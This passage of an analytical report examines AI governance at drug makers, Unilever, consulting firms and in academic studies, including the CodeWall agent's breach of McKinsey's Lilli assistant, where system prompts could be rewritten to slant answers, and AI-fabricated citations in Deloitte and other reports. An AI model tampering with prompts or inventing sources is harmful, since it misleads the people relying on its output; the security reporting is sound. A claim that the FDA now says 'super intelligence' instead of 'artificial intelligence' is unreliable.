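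The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the draft annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency was reassessing the exclusion and asked experts which guardrails and other controls could make generative AI acceptable. In February the EMA expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. The annex was still a draft in early November. Until the final version appears, a drug maker cannot know whether a language model it tests today will be allowed in critical work.

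### Rules outside the factory

The assistant that summarizes nurses' reports falls outside Annex 22, because monitoring side effects is not manufacturing. The EMA is preparing separate question-and-answer guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance and plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. It surveyed regulators and companies about what the guidance should cover, and in the early results they considered human oversight the most critical topic.

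*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the period after a drug goes on sale, according to the legal blog Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It does not cover drug discovery.

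The FDA's question is whether a model's output is credible for a particular purpose, which it calls the "context of use". The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes a seven-step assessment in which the risk of the model determines how much evidence a company needs. For the summarising assistant, the steps could look like this:

1. Define the question, such as which medicines the patient took before developing jaundice.
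2. Define the context of use: the model drafts a summary, and a safety officer compares it with the report.
3. Assess the risk if the officer relies on a wrong summary.
4. Plan the tests, for example on 1,000 past reports, including misspelt medicines and reports in several languages.
5. Run the tests.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

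This suits a licensed model better than Annex 22 does, because the drug maker can do most of it with black-box access. But the drug maker still cannot see the provider's training data, and IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, lists separate training and test data among the things that support a model's credibility under the guidance.

The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left, which made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Readers looking for newer guidance may need to search for "super intelligence," the term the FDA (2026) now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

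Drug makers cannot treat AI as unregulated while the FDA's AI guidance is unfinished. In April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter with a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing, according to Scilife.

### Unilever's review from proposal to approval

Unilever, the British consumer goods company, has described its AI review process in more detail than Novartis or Sanofi. The fullest account is MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Ethics at Unilever*, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. It relies on accounts from Unilever's managers and the founders of Holistic AI, a London company that has been Unilever's formal partner for AI risk assessment since 2021 and supplies the software for the process.

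One project in the article involved the sales agents at Unilever's cosmetics counters in department stores. A team wanted the agents to take a daily selfie, which an AI system would use to register their attendance. Later, the system might also judge whether their appearance was appropriate.

Under Unilever's process, a team proposes an AI project before building it by entering the details on Holistic AI's platform. These include the purpose, the business case, the owner, the data, the type of AI, any outside supplier and how much the system will do on its own. The platform then scores the project's risks in explainability, robustness, efficacy, bias and privacy. Unilever included efficacy because some of its early AI systems were fair enough but ineffective. For example, a cash-flow forecast may raise no fairness concerns but still be wrong.

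Unilever's staff review each proposal, and outside experts examine the more complex ones. The reviewers tell the project team which risks to deal with. After development, Unilever or an outside party runs statistical tests for bias and can check how well the system works. Each project receives a red, amber or green rating when it enters the process, after further analysis, and after the team has made its final changes.

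At the last of these, a red rating means Unilever should not deploy the system. Amber means some acceptable risk remains and the business owner takes responsibility for it, and green means the system adds no risk. A senior executive board with members from legal, human resources, and data and technology makes the final decision.

The selfie project first received a red rating. It improved to amber after the team decided that a person should check any photos the system flagged and take responsibility for what happened next. This is the clearest example at any of these companies of a review changing a system, but the change was fairly modest. Agents would still send a selfie every day, and the article does not explain whether the plan to judge their appearance remained.

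Only a handful of several hundred proposals had received a red rating by then, and the teams behind all of them reached amber. This could mean that early advice fixes most problems, or that the board rarely refuses anything. The article does not give the number of teams that withdrew a proposal before the final rating, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

The process has since changed. Giles Pavey, Unilever's global director of data science, described it in October 2025 at a conference of the British accountancy body ICAEW. According to ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), Unilever now looks at risks to safety, its reputation and its finances. Any tool that could pose one of these risks counts as red until the review shows it is amber or green, so the people who want the tool have to make the case for it.

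The financial category covers mistakes that an ethics review alone would miss. One of Unilever's systems determines what its factories will make, and Pavey pointed out that they would make 200 million items the next day. If those were the wrong items, the company could lose a great deal of money without treating anyone unfairly.

### How many systems Unilever has reviewed

Unilever's published numbers are hard to reconcile. In August 2024, the company's *The EU AI Act has arrived* reported that it had more than 500 AI systems in operation and had recently reached 150 "projects assured". Yet the earlier article had already reported ratings for several hundred proposals. In 2025, Pavey gave different figures again, of about 50 systems when the monitoring began two years before and "hundreds" by the time he spoke.

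These numbers probably refer to different things. A proposal may never become a system, one project may include several systems, and "assured" may refer only to projects that completed every stage. Dividing 150 by 500 would therefore not show that Unilever had reviewed 30 per cent of its AI. Unilever's more recent statement on AI, *Our position on*, describes the process but gives no new totals.

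Counting AI systems may soon stop making sense. Pavey expected every piece of Unilever's IT to include some AI within a year or two. If so, a review that begins when an employee proposes a project will miss the AI that arrives in software updates.

A 2026 job advert suggests that Unilever knows about this gap. Unilever's *Senior Manager* advertises a post in Bangalore for someone with at least 15 years' experience to run the technology behind its AI assurance. The manager would set and enforce standards for outside AI vendors, software services and AI components inside other products, and would also handle monitoring after deployment. The advert shows what Unilever wants to do, which may differ from what it does now.

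The advert calls for "touchless" assurance, meaning a review that needs little or no human work. Unilever had the same aim in the earlier article, where a manager expected software to assess most cases automatically from the project team's information, freeing experts for difficult cases. But the software could miss uses that the team didn't foresee. For example, a team that believes its chatbot will only answer questions about shampoo will not report that customers may ask it about a rash.

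ICAEW describes Holistic AI as giving Unilever an impartial view of how effective and fair Unilever's AI systems are. Holistic AI has some independence because it does not build those systems, but Unilever pays it as a supplier. When a system it reviews runs on a licensed frontier model, Holistic AI would normally have no more access to the model than Unilever does.

### The Consumer Goods Forum's framework

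Smaller companies in the sector may not be able to afford a process like Unilever's. In May 2026 the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry body for retailers and manufacturers, published templates for them in *From principle to practice*. It proposes four roles: a business leader who owns the project, technical reviewers, legal or ethics reviewers, and a person or committee that gives final approval. A department head can approve a low-risk project, while a high-risk one needs approval from a formal committee with members from several departments.

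The framework makes the head of each business activity responsible for the AI used in it, so a brand manager answers for a marketing tool and a supply chain director for a forecasting model. A company that is just starting can use an informal checklist and have one manager approve projects. Later it can add a standard risk assessment and a committee, and eventually it can audit its main AI vendors.

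The nine questions for vendors are less suited to licensed models. They cover subjects such as bias tests, data storage, human oversight and whether the vendor will train models on the customer's data, but not which frontier model the vendor's product runs on or whether the vendor will tell customers before replacing it. A shampoo maker could get good answers to all nine and still not know that its customer-service chatbot had changed models. Adding questions on those two points could close much of this gap.

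The Forum also describes checking vendors as a job for each company, "not a collective assessment of suppliers". Competition law may be one reason for this. As a result, hundreds of companies may send similar questionnaires to the same few suppliers, and a small manufacturer has little influence if a supplier answers vaguely. The framework offers useful templates, but it isn't evidence that any company uses them.

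### Who can refuse a deployment

| Company or framework | Risk classes | Covers purchased AI | Who can refuse a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, 2022 | Low, medium, high | Yes | Not stated; the AI resolution board monitors projects |
| Novartis, 2024–26 | Low, mid, high, forbidden | Yes | Not stated; nor is who decides that a use is forbidden |
| Sanofi, undated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
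| Unilever, from 2021 | Red, amber, green | Yes | A senior executive board |
| Consumer Goods Forum template, 2026 | Low, high | Yes | A department head or a committee, depending on the risk |

On this evidence, Unilever looks better organised than the drug makers, but the comparison leaves out the drug makers' quality units, which US manufacturing rules required before the companies used AI. These units have the authority to reject products and procedures, so a quality manager who does not trust an AI tool on the production line can block it without consulting an AI committee. That authority does not cover tools that write advertisements or screen job applicants. Outsiders can judge the oversight of those tools only from the published descriptions of AI governance.

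The two sectors also define serious harm differently. Draft Annex 22 covers risks to patients, product quality and data reliability, and a purely financial loss does not make an application critical. Unilever's process includes financial and reputational harm, so its reviewers have reason to examine a factory-planning system that poses no risk of injury. For the same reason, a profitable tool with a small safety risk may look more acceptable at Unilever than under GMP, although the company has published no case to test this.

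The public accounts contain even less about withdrawing a system than about refusing to launch one. Annex 22 would require a drug maker to assess any change to a model and justify a decision not to retest. At Unilever, the owner of an amber-rated system is responsible for its remaining risks, but the company does not explain who can switch the system off if the provider changes the model and the answers get worse.

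## Consulting firms as users and sellers of AI safety work

Consulting firms use licensed models in their own work, as drug makers and consumer goods companies do. They also build applications for those companies and sell them advice on AI risk. The largest include the strategy firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the technology consultancy Accenture, and the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which also audit companies' accounts.

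Suppose a drug maker hires a consulting firm to build an assistant that summarises side-effect reports. The firm's staff may use an internal chatbot to research the drug maker's business, so the firm has to keep one client's secrets from reaching another and keep false statements out of its own reports. The firm also writes the assistant's system prompt and guardrails, and a mistake in them could harm the drug maker's patients after the consultants have moved on to another client. The firm may also sell the drug maker advice on which controls it needs, and it is more likely to win that work if its own controls look good.

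A consulting firm's roles as user and seller of AI safety work can support each other, since a firm that has had to control its own chatbot knows the practical difficulties. The roles conflict when the firm judges the safety of something it earns money from, or when admitting a failure would make its advice harder to sell.

### How BCG reviews its projects

BCG reviews its own AI systems and those it builds for clients in the same way, according to a case study in IAPP's governance report. Before a project starts, the consultants get an initial assessment of its risks and the guardrails it will need. If the project goes ahead, specialists fully assess its business, technical, security, data protection, legal and responsible AI risks. They record the results in a tool that BCG built because it found no product that met its needs. During development they add any new risks and the measures taken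 against them, and the executive sponsoring the project can follow the changes.

BCG sends high-risk projects to its Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives with some permanent and some rotating members. The council and the chief AI ethics officer, Steven Mills, oversee the process. BCG counts a system as high-risk if it is high-risk under the law, makes consequential decisions, or falls into one of BCG's own categories, such as systems that may involve children.

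Mökander and colleagues feared that managers might outsource risky projects to avoid an internal review, but a manager who outsourced one to BCG would still face BCG's review. IAPP describes that review as running from the first idea to delivery, so it is unclear who checks the assistant later, when the drug maker is running it and the provider replaces the model. BCG supplied the information for the case study, which includes no example of a project that the council refused.

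BCG also publishes ARTKIT, an open-source toolkit for testing and red teaming generative AI applications. A tester uses it to generate prompts, send them to the application and have another model score the answers. It can also simulate longer conversations in which one model plays a difficult user. For the drug maker's assistant, a tester could generate hundreds of reports with misspelt medicine names and count how many summaries omit a medicine. This requires only black-box access. The scoring model can make mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of its scores. IAPP's case study does not mention ARTKIT, and the toolkit's public availability does not show how often BCG's own teams use it.

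### What Deloitte, KPMG and Accenture have disclosed

Deloitte has revealed more about its internal rules than most firms because it had to explain an error to the Australian government in September 2025. Its letter, which Australia's Department of Finance released under freedom of information law, describes MyAssist, Deloitte's platform for everyday use of generative AI. MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in a private cloud that Deloitte managed, so that prompts and answers would stay confidential. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the project had learned about the technology's limits, the handling of confidential data and the need to check outputs against their sources. It also had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

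The private cloud addresses confidentiality, which is probably what clients ask about first. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, so Deloitte relied on its staff for that.

In an interview published by KPMG (2026), Zia Shah, chief information security officer at KPMG's Canadian firm, described how the firm prepared its AI governance for outside certification. Shah said that staff defined which activities the governance system would cover, compared existing practices with the certification standard, and filled gaps in areas such as accountability, impact assessments and monitoring. They built on the firm's privacy, security, legal and audit functions to avoid creating parallel processes. The interview does not include the size of the team or the name of anyone who can stop a project.

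In a May 2024 announcement, Accenture described a programme with measures to reduce risks, monitoring after deployment and responsible AI training for more than 742,000 people. Such training can tell staff what they may not paste into a chatbot, but the number of people trained does not measure how many mistakes were avoided.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

Several consulting firms have obtained certificates under ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers leadership, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, data, suppliers, monitoring and internal audits. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside auditor that these arrangements exist and that people follow them.

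KPMG's US firm announced its certificate in November 2025 (KPMG, 2025). KPMG's international organisation followed in December, by which time its firms in Australia, Spain and India also had certificates, according to KPMG (2025). The Canadian firm announced its own in 2026. BCG (2026) announced a certificate in January and described itself as "the only premium consulting firm" to have one, which is accurate only if KPMG is not considered a premium consulting firm.

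The certificate covers a management system within a defined scope. An auditor might check that someone is responsible for each AI tool and that the firm keeps records of its reviews, but does not certify the licensed model or the accuracy of any particular answer. BCG nevertheless tells clients that its certificate gives them confidence that "all of BCG's AI engagements" meet recognised standards. Its announcement does not state the certificate's scope.

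A KPMG report on customer experience and AI agents, published in October 2025, illustrates the difference. It came out shortly before KPMG received its US and international certificates. In June 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators disputed its claims about their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The report had stayed online for about six months after KPMG International received its certificate.

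This does not prove that the certified system failed. The certificate may not have covered the report or the people who wrote it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed. But a client who took the certificate as a guarantee of KPMG's published work would have been mistaken. Clients would do better to ask what the certificate covers and who checks the firm's reports.

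### Where selling advice gets in the way

In an interview, KPMG Canada calls itself "Client Zero", meaning that it tried its recommendations on itself. It also offers to assess whether clients are ready for ISO 42001, help fix the gaps, conduct internal audits and facilitate certification. If one firm designed a client's controls and then audited them, its auditors would have a reason to go easy on their colleagues' work.

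Accredited certification bodies are not allowed to advise on management systems, so the firm that prepares a company for ISO 42001 should not also issue the certificate. KPMG's US and Canadian firms got their ISO 42001 certificates from another company, Schellman. Some consulting firms are also entering the certification business. PwC Canada (2026) advertises itself as the first of the North American Big Four to offer ISO 42001 certification. A buyer can ask whether the certifier is accredited and whether any related firm has advised the company. BSI, a certification body, has warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. BSI had just received two accreditations and would benefit if buyers took the warning seriously.

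Consulting firms can also use their internal AI governance to develop what they sell. At Kroll, a risk advisory firm that IAPP profiled, the group that oversees the firm's own AI includes sales staff alongside lawyers and data scientists, and its members inform what Kroll delivers to clients. Accenture went further and built a responsible AI platform that draws on its internal programme and more than 1,000 client projects, according to Digitalisation World's *Accenture and AWS collaborate*. The platform runs on AWS, and a drug maker that asks Accenture whether to get its model through AWS should know about this partnership.

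A consulting firm's own experience with AI probably improves its advice. A consultant who has tried to list every AI tool in a company of 40,000 people will know which ones are easy to miss. But the most useful experience includes failures, and a firm that sells AI governance has a commercial reason to hide them. Outsiders revealed the two failures described next.

### The breach of McKinsey's assistant Lilli

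Lilli is an internal AI assistant that McKinsey built around other companies' models. Consultants use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and ask questions. In early 2025, McKinsey's technology chief, quoted in The Stack, said Lilli used models from the AI companies OpenAI and Cohere to find relevant passages and OpenAI's GPT-4o to label them.

On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security startup, used an AI agent to attack Lilli, McKinsey's AI assistant, without a password or inside knowledge. Within two hours the agent could read and change Lilli's main database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. It got in through an SQL injection flaw, a type of database vulnerability that security specialists have known about since the 1990s. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, and 95 system prompts and model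 configurations that the agent could access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CodeWall's agent finds the flaw and gets into the database |
| 1 March | CodeWall emails McKinsey's security team |
| 2 March | McKinsey's security chief asks for detailed evidence, and McKinsey closes the way in |
| 9 March | CodeWall publishes its account |
| 11 March | McKinsey publishes a statement |

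The agent could have rewritten the system prompts as well as reading them. Suppose a consultant was using Lilli to assess a small drug company that a client wanted to buy. An intruder could have added an instruction to play down side effects, and the consultant would have had little reason to distrust the firm's own tool. A single edit could have affected the work of thousands of consultants. CodeWall does not report that anyone made such a change.

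McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts are mostly compatible. The security commentator Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), points out that CodeWall emphasises what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey's reply is about what someone actually accessed. Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals, which may be counts of database rows that the agent never opened. McKinsey's statement covers client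 information but not employee information, and CodeWall says its agent retrieved at least one real employee identifier.

CodeWall had a commercial interest in making the breach sound large. It sells automated security testing, and its post ends by inviting companies to try the product. Many later articles repeat its numbers but do not independently confirm them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* (2026) lists only one report, CodeWall's own post. Some of CodeWall's wording is also too strong. CodeWall claims that a rewritten prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian replies that this depends on how the company logs database changes.

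This failure arose in McKinsey's application. CodeWall needed neither the weights of OpenAI's models nor OpenAI's help to find the flaw, and McKinsey fixed it itself. Ordinary security measures would have prevented the breach or limited the damage. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends requiring authentication throughout, restricting access to prompts, keeping earlier versions of them and checking for unauthorised changes.

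CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey's policy of inviting outsiders to report vulnerabilities did help. Kiledjian questioned whether the policy covered a test of Lilli's live database, while Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports that the test was part of McKinsey's disclosure programme. Either way, the policy gave CodeWall someone to write to, and McKinsey blocked the access route a day after CodeWall's email.

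### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its system for penalising benefit recipients who miss their obligations. The system had to follow the law, so Deloitte examined both its computer code and the rules behind it. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

Before using AI on the code, Deloitte asked the department for permission in a proposal that set out the tools, the risks and the safeguards. After an internal assessment, the department approved a set of tools based on ChatGPT, which it licensed itself and ran in its own cloud account.

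At the end of the project, the team also used AI for two smaller tasks. It used MyAssist and ChatGPT to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations. A language model completing a partial citation can make up the missing parts. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A journalist contacted the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. Letters and emails the department released show that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist's enquiry, used the article to support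 a design recommendation on a different subject. That is more serious than a formatting error, because a reader who trusted the footnote would think the recommendation had academic support.

Deloitte and its client department then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the client of the cause of the errors. The client wrote back on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. According to this letter, Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The client asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11.

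Deloitte paid the refund, which CFO Dive confirmed with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The refund was about 22 per cent of the contract's original value. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report, and Deloitte then corrected the citations and the summary of the court case. It maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department published the new version in October and replaced it with another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

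Deloitte also updated the report's description of its methods to mention AI. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte said it had added a mention of the tools the department had approved for the code. It did not list disclosing the use of AI for the citations, which had probably caused the errors.

The failure came from how Deloitte used the model. The model produced the false references, but Deloitte's staff chose the task, and the firm's rules already required them to check the answers. Rudge had no access to MyAssist, and anyone could have looked for the two books in a library catalogue. Having the model's weights would not have helped Deloitte, because nobody can tell from them whether a book was ever published. Deloitte would have caught these errors if it had required someone who did not write the report to open every cited source before release.

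The policy on telling clients might also have helped, because if the department had known about the AI-completed citations in June, it could have checked them or asked Deloitte to. But Deloitte's formal request for permission covered the large technical job, and the errors came from small tasks at the end. A review like Unilever's, which begins with a project proposal, would also miss such tasks.

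### Why these cases give no failure rate

The failure rate of consulting firms' AI-assisted work is unknown. Nobody outside Deloitte, for example, knows how many reports its staff wrote with AI in 2025, and the public count of failures includes only those that someone found and disclosed.

Similar cases have accumulated since:

- Deloitte cited several fake studies, attached to real researchers' names, in a health report for a Canadian province, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*.
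- A 2025 report by EY's Canadian firm had 27 citations, of which 16 were to sources that do not exist, according to Raconteur.
- PwC published four reports in the Middle East with fake footnotes and made-up sources, according to Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*.
- Accenture faced accusations of up to 15 invented citations and case studies, as reported by Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*.

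These cases make it hard to dismiss the Australian report as one team's bad luck, but they don't show how common faulty reports are. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* explains that the company found the KPMG report through an automated search, as part of a series on reports with hallucinated citations. A search for faulty reports doesn't measure how many reports are sound. GPTZero also sells a citation checker, so it benefits from each new case, although anyone can check its findings by looking up the sources.

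Published reports may also differ from the rest of a firm's work. Suppose a firm writes 5,000 reports a year and publishes 100, and outsiders find false citations in two of those. The rate among published reports is at least 2 per cent, but the rate among the other 4,900 could be higher or lower, since some clients might check confidential advice closely and others might not read it.

The known cases are also skewed towards failures that outsiders can detect. Security researchers can find an exposed database, and academics can notice when they are credited with books they never wrote. If a licensed model subtly favoured one supplier whenever consultants asked it to compare several, neither group would be likely to notice. The Lilli and Deloitte cases therefore cannot establish that faults in applications and their use are more common than faults in the models.

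## What researchers saw inside companies

Most academic research on responsible AI staff relies on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments, and in three, researchers watched and questioned people as they worked.

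Interviewees can mention things a company would leave out of its own case study. But they can also misjudge why a colleague ignored their advice, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to be interviewed. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI and has its own responsible AI programme, though the review is unflattering to the industry.

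### More formal roles, but weak support

Early studies mostly found that employees who cared about fairness tested models on their own initiative, sometimes after what one study called "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, according to Deng and colleagues, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, regular tests and review committees. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation.

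More than 120 of the 161 papers say that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. A paper counts even if only a few of its interviewees complained, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect it. But the complaint appears in papers from 2019 to 2025, so creating formal roles did not end it.

More than 100 papers report that tools and guidelines are too general for the work people do. Many fairness toolkits, for example, suit models that classify people, such as loan applicants, but offer little help with judging a chatbot's conversation. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A drug maker checking whether summaries leave out medicines would probably have to write its own test. Only 19 of the papers proposed something designed for a particular application,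 industry or stage of development.

The review contains less about licensed models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues doubt that all the findings apply to generative AI. A few recent papers describe how responsibility becomes unclear when several companies contribute to one product and each lacks information that another holds. Researchers have also rarely studied procurement staff, who may be the only people at a deployer who negotiate with the provider.

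Staff who want more support from their managers cite reputation, long-term profit and regulation, among other reasons. Requests from customers can also help. In two studies, work on explaining a model's outputs gained support once customers asked for it. A drug maker that asks a software supplier for its error rates may therefore help the supplier's safety staff get more support.

Regulation also persuades managers, sometimes before it takes effect, but they may respond with paperwork. Deng and colleagues compare this with American anti-discrimination law, where research found that courts accepted companies' procedures as evidence of good conduct even when their practices had not changed.

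### Risk templates that staff ignored

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw such paperwork being produced. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, totalling about 22 hours, and interviewed staff. The organisation did not allow recordings, so the researchers took more than 50 pages of notes.

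The organisation had a committed governance team, which wrote templates, ran training and coached colleagues individually. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One of them completed only the part of a system design template that helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if she had to. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

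In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to think of AI harm as bias by race or gender, and so overlooked privacy and safety problems in projects that involved neither.

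The researchers studied one organisation and observed meetings rather than everyday work. But they saw staff skip the templates, which a survey of whether companies have templates would not show.

### An experiment with vivid stories

Nahar and colleagues then tested whether stories could make people think harder about harm. They recruited practitioners through LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack group, using adverts about evaluating models in general to avoid attracting only enthusiasts for responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 people.

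Each participant completed two tasks from Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own. One task covered unfair access to resources and opportunities, and the other covered stereotyping and demeaning outputs. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either plain or vivid stories about harm from their own system, all written by a language model.

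The plain stories came from a single prompt. The vivid ones, which the paper calls "sticky stories", came from a longer process that selected for surprising, severe and concrete harms. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
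|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, people who saw vivid stories took twice as long as people who saw plain stories, and about three times as long as they had taken on the first task. The paper's introduction says they spent ten times more time identifying harms, which the results do not support in the ordinary sense of the words. A figure like ten can only come from comparing how much each group's time increased between tasks. The average increases were 11.2 minutes for vivid stories and 0.8 minutes for plain ones, and even their ratio is 14.

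The vivid-story group was already faster on the first task, but the difference between the groups on the second task remained large after the researchers adjusted for this. Because the task without stories always came first, a group's improvement could partly reflect practice. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, since both groups had the same practice.

Participants who spent more time did not necessarily think more, because they could ask for extra stories, and one person spent 31 minutes working through five. The new categories of harm are better evidence, because they show that people considered problems they had missed before. But the researchers counted categories without judging how likely or serious each harm was. The process favoured dramatic stories, and in a separate check a language model rated 89 per cent of the vivid stories as relevant, compared with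 98 per cent of the plain ones. Some of the longer lists may therefore contain far-fetched harms.

The experiment gives little evidence about what people did afterwards. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as stricter data labelling or more safety checks, while the other three reported little or no change. These answers were self-reported, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also did not test the stories at the organisation they had observed, so nobody knows whether its data scientists would have stopped skipping sections.

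A vivid story about the drug maker's summarising assistant might describe a patient who dies because a summary left out the second medicine. The story could prompt a developer to test for missing medicines, though someone with more authority might still have to act on the result.

### Central control and local discretion

Large companies also have to decide how much AI governance to leave to their divisions. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The paper does not name the company, but five of the nine authors work at the luxury goods group LVMH and the other four at Stanford.

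From June 2024 to May 2025, the researchers examined AI systems for tasks such as recommending products and forecasting sales. The company chose the systems, giving priority to frequently used or high-risk ones. The researchers collected written answers, interviewed technical, legal and business staff, and read internal documents. They did not examine code or test any model, and they looked only at AI the company had developed itself.

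The group's charter formally applied to every unit, but the group had no finished system for checking compliance. The charter's influence depended on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who cared about the subject. Some units measured fairness, while others looked only at performance. High-risk projects often had no single route to a more senior decision-maker, and a unit could deal with an incident without telling the rest of the company.

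Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose dividing the work into three layers. The corporate group sets minimum standards for all units, including a checklist that identifies high-risk uses. A central team provides tools, training and advice. Each unit then applies the standards, monitors its own systems and reports incidents. AstraZeneca had also let its business areas build their own governance, with central guidance.

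This seems a sensible division, since staff in a hotel business know more about their guests than head office does. But the researchers did not test the framework, and it leaves open who decides when a unit wants to launch something that the central team considers dangerous. They recommend "visibility over control", which helps head office find out about such a launch but not prevent it.

A company that licenses its models may find central oversight easier because, if all units reach the models through one contract and one internal platform, head office can see which applications use them and can cut off access. If a unit bought finished software containing a model, this oversight would not cover it.

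### What gives a safety team power

A safety team could get its power from a mandatory review, its own budget, a reporting line to senior management or a right to stop deployment. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most detailed evidence on what happens when teams lack these. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms. They had approached more than 150, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

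Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked without mandatory reviews, which stop a project from continuing until someone has assessed it. They had to persuade product teams to work with them. One director, whose company had faced repeated criticism for racial bias in its algorithms, had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to. Teams that did ask for advice often came just before launch, when changes were expensive. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, so the timing of a review also matters.

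Requiring an assessment can get people to fill in a form without thinking about it. Seven participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues worked at companies that already required such assessments. The three of them who saw plain stories mostly listed obvious harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?"

Staff may take a requirement more seriously if they can see whom it helps. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up that builds software for industrial workplaces on models it does not train. The start-up held an ISO 42001 certificate, which several consulting firms also advertise. Yet before the study, its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely read. Jarvers was the governance officer, so he had unusual access but also a stake in the result.

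Eight employees spent 90 minutes assessing 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. They rated logging as valuable because it would let them trace errors that customers reported. They placed formal risk management and technical documentation in the "Money Pit" section of a chart, meant for high-effort, low-impact work, and thought both mainly served auditors. They struggled to work out what the rules on training data required of a company that doesn't train models.

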